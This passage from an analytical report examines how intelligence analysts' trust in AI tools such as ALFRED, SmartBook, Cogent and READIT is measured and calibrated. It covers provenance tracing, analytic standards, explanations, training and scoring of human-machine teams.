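The two participants considered an article's date, title, source and author, and whether it contained the keywords. They tended to open a good article before deciding, but rejected poor ones without opening them. This saves time, but it could lead an analyst to miss an important report with an unhelpful title.

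These habits make trust hard to infer from clicks. An analyst may open an article because he doubts ALFRED's recommendation or because the title interests him. If he rejects the article without opening it, he may distrust ALFRED, or he may generally trust it but dislike this one article. A model that counts every rejection as a fall in trust will trigger trust repair even when the analyst's trust has not fallen.

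The researchers followed the walkthrough with a two-day workshop on how ALFRED could respond to users. They drew options from research on trust repair, including apologies, explanations of failures and requests for help. They then ran tests in which the AI could intervene when the model's predictions did not match a user's actions, which they describe as an opportunity to "build trust". They examined users' behaviour, impressions and answers to questions. These measures can show whether users come to think better of ALFRED, but a commander also needs to know whether users answer his question correctly more often.

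### Measuring trust during the work

Asking people how much they trust a machine avoids having to infer it from their clicks, but it interrupts them. Hartzler and colleagues (2023) tested a quick method, the Continuous Online Numerical Score, in which operators rate their trust with a number at intervals during a mission. The ratings helped distinguish operators who complied with the system's recommendations from those who checked or rejected them. Later work extends the method to fighter pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft in a simulator. The aim is to build a display that gives pilots more or less information when their trust does not match the machine's reliability.

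The link with behaviour is encouraging because questionnaires predicted reliance poorly in Stephen Hood's experiments with professionals and in the comparison of West Point cadets with the public.

Even an accurate rating doesn't measure the machine's reliability. A pilot who gives the highest rating and never checks anything is well calibrated if the machine is nearly perfect, but in danger if it isn't. If his rating rises, he may have become careless or correctly noticed that the machine has improved.

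A system that intervenes automatically must also detect overtrust accurately. Suppose an analyst overtrusts his software in 10 of 100 sessions, and a monitor detects 8 of those but also raises a false alarm in 18 of the other 90. Only 8 of its 26 interventions, or 31%, would be justified. The other 18 would warn him to be more suspicious when his trust was already well calibrated. If he followed those warnings, he would start to reject good information, and if he learned that most warnings were mistaken, he would ignore the monitor.

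An agency could measure excessive reliance more directly by planting outputs it knows are wrong and counting how many an analyst accepts. It would have to do this in training, or have a reliable way to remove the planted errors before anyone put them in a report. It would also have to plant many errors for each analyst. If an analyst accepted 6 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for his true rate would run from 12% to 54%, which is too wide to tell whether he needs help. The method is more practical for comparing two versions of a tool across a large group of analysts.

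ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory that works on intelligence and security, is funding a study by Arizona State University. According to ARLIS's *Advancing Trust in Human-Machine Systems*, the study aims instead to identify what increases the adoption of AI for intelligence tasks and to validate a tool for measuring "trustability". Wider adoption is useful if analysts are rejecting good software, but a feature that increases the adoption of good and bad software alike would increase overtrust.

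### Tracing a conclusion to its sources

Provenance tools make the machine's work easier to check, without trying to change how much the analyst trusts it. *SmartBook*, for example, writes situation reports for intelligence analysts. According to *SmartBook* (2023), the user chooses an event on a timeline, then a strategic question about it, and reads a summary that answers the question. The user can list the claims in the summary, see which words express each one, look up details of the source, and read the passage the claim came from.

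This addresses the problem of a label that passes through several reports until nobody knows where it came from. It also makes checks worthwhile at lower chances of error. If an error would do as much harm as losing 100 hours of an analyst's work, a claim that takes 10 minutes to trace is worth tracing whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 600. If tracing takes 30 seconds, the threshold drops to 1 in 12,000. Quicker tracing helps only if the analyst does it, though, and a page full of links can look well researched to someone who opens none of them.

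In an editing study, analysts removed little of the text that *SmartBook* had generated. The text may have needed few corrections, or the analysts may have accepted it too readily. To find out which, the researchers would have to plant false claims in some reports and see whether analysts who could trace the sources removed more of them than analysts who could not. Without that comparison, the study is better evidence that the drafts are useful than that tracing sources protects against errors.

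Cogent, an assistant described in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019), helps an analyst diagram the argument for each answer he proposes to a question. The diagram connects the evidence to intermediate conclusions and then to the final conclusion. It also records how credible each piece of evidence is, how strongly it supports the conclusion, and which assumptions fill the gaps. When evidence changes, Cogent updates the rest of the analysis automatically.

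The automatic update lets an analyst see what he would conclude without a particular source. Suppose again that a claim about a launcher starts at odds of 1 to 9, and that a radar image and a radio intercept each multiply the odds by four. Together they raise the probability to 64%. If the image turns out to be fake, the software can remove it and lower the probability to 31%.

This works only if the software has a record of which reports depend on the image. Suppose that two agencies each wrote a report about it and the software counts them as independent. With the intercept, they raise the probability to 88%. Deleting one report leaves the other in place, so the probability falls only to 64% when it should fall to 31%. Analysts tend to lose the information about shared sources when they reword and combine reports.

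Cogent expresses probabilities in words instead of exact numbers. One simple rule for calculating with such words is to give a conclusion the probability set by its strongest supporting argument. Under that rule, counting a copy of a report cannot make an analyst more confident, but neither can an independent report of the same strength, which should count as corroboration. Whatever rule is used to combine evidence, the analyst still needs to know whether the sources are independent.

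Cogent's developers argue that setting out arguments explicitly avoids many biases. They base this on how the tool works, which is weaker evidence than a fall in analysts' errors. An analyst who overtrusts a detector can still rate its label as highly credible evidence, and Cogent will carry the mistake through the whole diagram. However, a colleague can see the rating and challenge it.

Another approach is to use software to assess the credibility of documents. Charles River Analytics, an American AI company, joined Raytheon BBN to develop tools that detect linguistic signs of bias and report credibility to military analysts, as part of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The company argues that analysts currently make these judgements by hand, only as fast as they can read, while adversaries are producing more propaganda.

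Bias in a document's language is different from error in its content, since an angry eyewitness may be telling the truth and a forger can write in a neutral tone. A credibility score can help an analyst choose what to read closely, but an analyst who treated it as a measure of truth would be relying on one machine to guard against overtrust of another.

### Building analytic standards into the interface

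The directive ICD 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to explain their sources and uncertainty. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (2021) turns the directive's standards into criteria for judging AI systems. The idea is that machine output used in an assessment should come with the same kind of explanation an analyst would give. The table applies four of the standards to the launcher detector from the earlier examples.

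| What the standard asks of an analyst | What the detector's screen could show |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of the sources, including possible deception | The type of sensor, the age of the image and any known use of decoys in the area |
| Separate information from assumptions and judgements | The original image next to the label, with the score that produced it |
| Explain why a judgement has changed or stayed the same | The new image that changed "lorry" to "launcher" |
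| Use visual material where it helps | The part of the vehicle that most influenced the label |

PADTHAI-MM (2024) is a method for designing AI systems around this scorecard. Its developers used it to build READIT, a research tool that helps users write intelligence reports, and made two versions for comparison. The high-standard version explains its output and gives information about the AI behind it. The low-standard version gives results with little indication of how it reached them.

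A related experiment by Salehi and colleagues (2023) tested high- and low-standard versions of two systems, one that summarised text for an investigative report and one that verified people's identities in a security check. The 177 participants, who were experts in the relevant work, generally gave the high-standard versions better marks on the scorecard. Those who gave a system better marks also reported trusting it more. But the researchers caution that a better score may not mean that the person and the machine perform better together.

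On this evidence, building the standards into an interface changes reported trust, but nobody has shown that it reduces errors. The link between ratings and trust may also arise because people who like a system rate it highly on everything, including its treatment of uncertainty, without examining it closely.

### When an explanation helps

Developers of these tools hope that explanations will help analysts tell right outputs from wrong ones. But an explanation can also make people accept every output more readily, and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 80 of them right. An analyst decides correctly when she accepts a right recommendation or rejects a wrong one.

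| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| An explanation that makes her accept more of everything | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 74 |
| An explanation that helps her tell them apart | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 |

With the merely persuasive explanation, she makes more correct decisions because the system is usually right, even though she also accepts more of its wrong recommendations. If only 40 of its 100 recommendations were right, the same explanation would reduce her correct decisions from 45 to 42. Researchers who test a good system and report only overall accuracy could therefore endorse an explanation that does harm when the system gets worse. They need to include enough wrong recommendations to report the results for those separately.

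Hood's experiments with professionals provide the best evidence so far that more detail can improve judgement. Accuracy rose without greater reliance on the AI, so the detail seems to have helped participants tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones rather than simply persuading them. However, the task was to count features in images or documents, and an analyst judging an enemy's intentions cannot check a suggestion by recounting.

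The Haifa experiment with imagery analysts is less reassuring, because knowing a detector's reliability did not consistently make them better at recognising targets. An analyst can use a system's average reliability to judge how cautious to be, but she also needs a clue to which of its outputs are wrong.

Language models can also write plausible explanations for wrong answers. A link to an original document protects an analyst better than a fluent account of the model's reasoning, because the analyst can check the claim against the document. A display that gave the strongest reason to doubt each identification might also help, but only if it did so for right and wrong identifications alike and the reasons differed in quality.

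### Training analysts

Supporters of AI literacy argue that people who understand how a system fails are more likely to notice when it does. The aircraft survey by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn supports this for people who know a lot about AI, but those who knew a little relied on AI advice more than beginners did. If knowledge caused that difference, a short introductory course could make analysts rely on AI more before they learn when they shouldn't.

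Knowing about AI in general may also be less useful to analysts than knowing about their own tools. The sailor who raised the false alarm on the aircraft carrier did not know about one setting in his ship's software, which a course on neural networks would not have covered. Training on such settings would have to change with each software update.

Skitka's lesson about errors of omission and commission is the clearest evidence that teaching can reduce mistakes, but it reduced only errors of commission, and the participants were students. It is unclear how much of the West Point cadets' advantage came from their education. An agency could get firmer evidence by randomly assigning analysts to a course and testing them months later with planted errors of both kinds.

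CREST set out to develop and test a method that helps analysts judge the value of information in reports. Its researchers wanted to know how much individual bias affects decisions, and whether decisions improve when analysts work with a group's judgements or receive feedback on their own consistency. In CREST's test of TIDE, seeing the group's decisions raised accuracy further. TIDE has a measured gain in accuracy, which most of these safeguards lack, but the test could not show whether a group would catch the program's mistakes.

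### What commanders can change

Training helps little if analysts' units give them no time to use it. Duffield argues in *Analytic Standards in the Context of Military Intelligence* that standards developed for long strategic assessments are hard to apply to tactical and operational work. Those standards assume that several analysts will review a product before it reaches its reader, and they treat rigour as the main measure of quality. A report on a moving launcher may be useless by the time a second reviewer approves it.

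Additional reviewers also help less if they share the same source of error. If two people each miss half of a detector's mistakes, only a quarter get past both when their misses are independent, but half still get through when both look at the same labelled box and overlook the same mistakes. The pairs in Skitka's experiment made as many errors as people working alone. A commander who can spare only one reviewer may do better to show that person the original image without the machine's label, so that the two judgements share fewer sources of error.

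The same reasoning supports asking analysts to record their own judgement before the label appears, as participants in the aircraft experiments did. This takes time and defeats the purpose of software that picks 590 images out of 10,000, so it would suit the few outputs on which someone might act immediately. Nobody has yet shown that it reduces errors among analysts.

Orders alone are unreliable, since the Haifa analysts overlooked some vehicles despite instructions to inspect them all. Equipment could record which objects an analyst has examined and remind him of the rest. Commanders also influence what analysts are willing to report, as the aftermath of the false alarm on the carrier showed. An analyst will report a doubtful label if he expects punishment for delay, but may hold back a real threat if he expects punishment for a false alarm.

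### Judging the analyst and the machine together

Most of these proposals assume that someone can find out whether the machine was right. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, accepts this assumption for machines that identify objects. An operator may be unsure of an identification at the time, but someone can in principle check it later and retrain the model if it was wrong. People can also base their trust in such systems on the quality and provenance of the data and on tests in different conditions.

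Pfaff argues that these grounds for trust are least helpful when AI generates plans or predictions. A forecast can be wrong even if all its sources are genuine and every quotation is accurate. TRUST'M would also be hard to apply here, because it requires an estimate of the machine's competence to compare with the analyst's trust. Pfaff therefore wants people to judge the human and the machine as one team, by how well they work together and adapt.

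Skitka's results illustrate why the team's performance matters. Her students did better with an automated aid than without one, but hardly better than if they had followed its advice every time. Their own judgement added almost nothing, and a questionnaire about trust could not have revealed that.

An agency could compare teams' predictions by scoring the probabilities they gave. One common method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower average is better. The agency could then check whether analysts with AI scored better than analysts without it, or than the AI alone.

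Checking whether a team's stated probabilities match outcomes takes many forecasts. If a team says "70%" for events that happen 60% of the time, an agency would need about 170 such forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the error. That is feasible for questions such as whether a ship will leave port this week, but not for questions about a country's foreign policy in ten years. By the time those answers were known, both the software and the analysts would have changed.

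A team score also has to be accompanied by separate tests of the model and the analysts. If a team's forecasts get worse, its commander needs to know whether the model has deteriorated, the analysts have stopped checking it, or the questions have become harder. Each problem needs a different remedy. For example, more training for the analysts will not fix a model that an adversary has fed false reports.
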